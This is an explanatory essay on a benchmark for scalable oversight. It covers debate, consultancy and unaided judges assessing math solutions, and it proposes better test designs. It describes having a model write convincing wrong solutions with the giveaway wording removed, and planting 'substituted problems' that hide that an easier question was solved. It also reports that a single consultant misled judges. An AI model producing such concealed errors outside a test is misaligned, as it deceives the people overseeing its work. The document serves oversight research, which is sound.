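For *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a plausible wrong solution to each of 100 school-level word problems. They told it to make conceptual errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, instead of arithmetic slips. For example, they suggested reading "4 more than last time" as though last time had been 4 more. The model drafted several solutions, evaluated them, and removed wording that would give the error away.

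Their measure compares how strongly a judge believes an agent that argues for the right answer with how strongly it believes one that argues for the wrong answer. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the advantage of honesty is

log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29.

The researchers prefer this measure to the judge's accuracy because a judge that believes everything would look accurate as long as the models are usually truthful. They reported results on a related measure that runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, a judge with no help scored 1.24, and a judge that heard one side's argument scored 1.23. When the judge could question a single adviser, the score fell to between 0.28 and 0.37, so conversation made the judge much easier to mislead. Debate's advantage is modest, since a score of 1.42 means the judge gave the right answer an average probability of about 86%, compared with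 81% for the judge alone. The experiment was also small, with GPT-4o mini as the only judge.

The benchmark probably contains few solutions that drop a condition of the problem. Its instructions favour wrong solutions that use every number in the problem, and they advise against leaving out the faulty step, because a judge might notice the gap. These choices make the errors more convincing, but they exclude solutions that ignore some of the information.

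A better way to plant a substituted problem is to remove a condition from a question, have a strong model solve the easier version, and present the result as an answer to the original question. The model doesn't have to fake a mistake, so its reasoning should look natural. The tester must confirm that the condition matters, as with a sensitivity check, and edit out any sentence that admits to solving the easier version. The test should also include correct solutions, to measure false alarms, and solutions with random slips, for comparison.

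Testers should then report false acceptance separately for each kind of error, because an average can favour the wrong method. Suppose two methods have the following results.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips accepted | 4% | 12% |
| Substituted problems accepted | 60% | 20% |
| All errors accepted, if 10% are substituted problems | 9.6% | 12.8% |
| All errors accepted, if 50% are substituted problems | 32% | 16% |

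Suppose oversight method A is better at catching random slips, and method B is better at catching answers to a simpler problem than the one asked. Method A would look better in a test where most errors are slips. But training a model with method A would remove mostly slips, leaving the errors that method B catches better.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also recommend looking at a method's worst results, because a single missed error can be catastrophic. That takes a large test. To show with 95% confidence that a method accepts fewer than 1% of substituted problems, a tester needs about 300 of them, and the method must reject them all. If several methods will be used together, the tester should run them on the same 300 problems and count how many every method accepts, instead of multiplying their separate acceptance rates.
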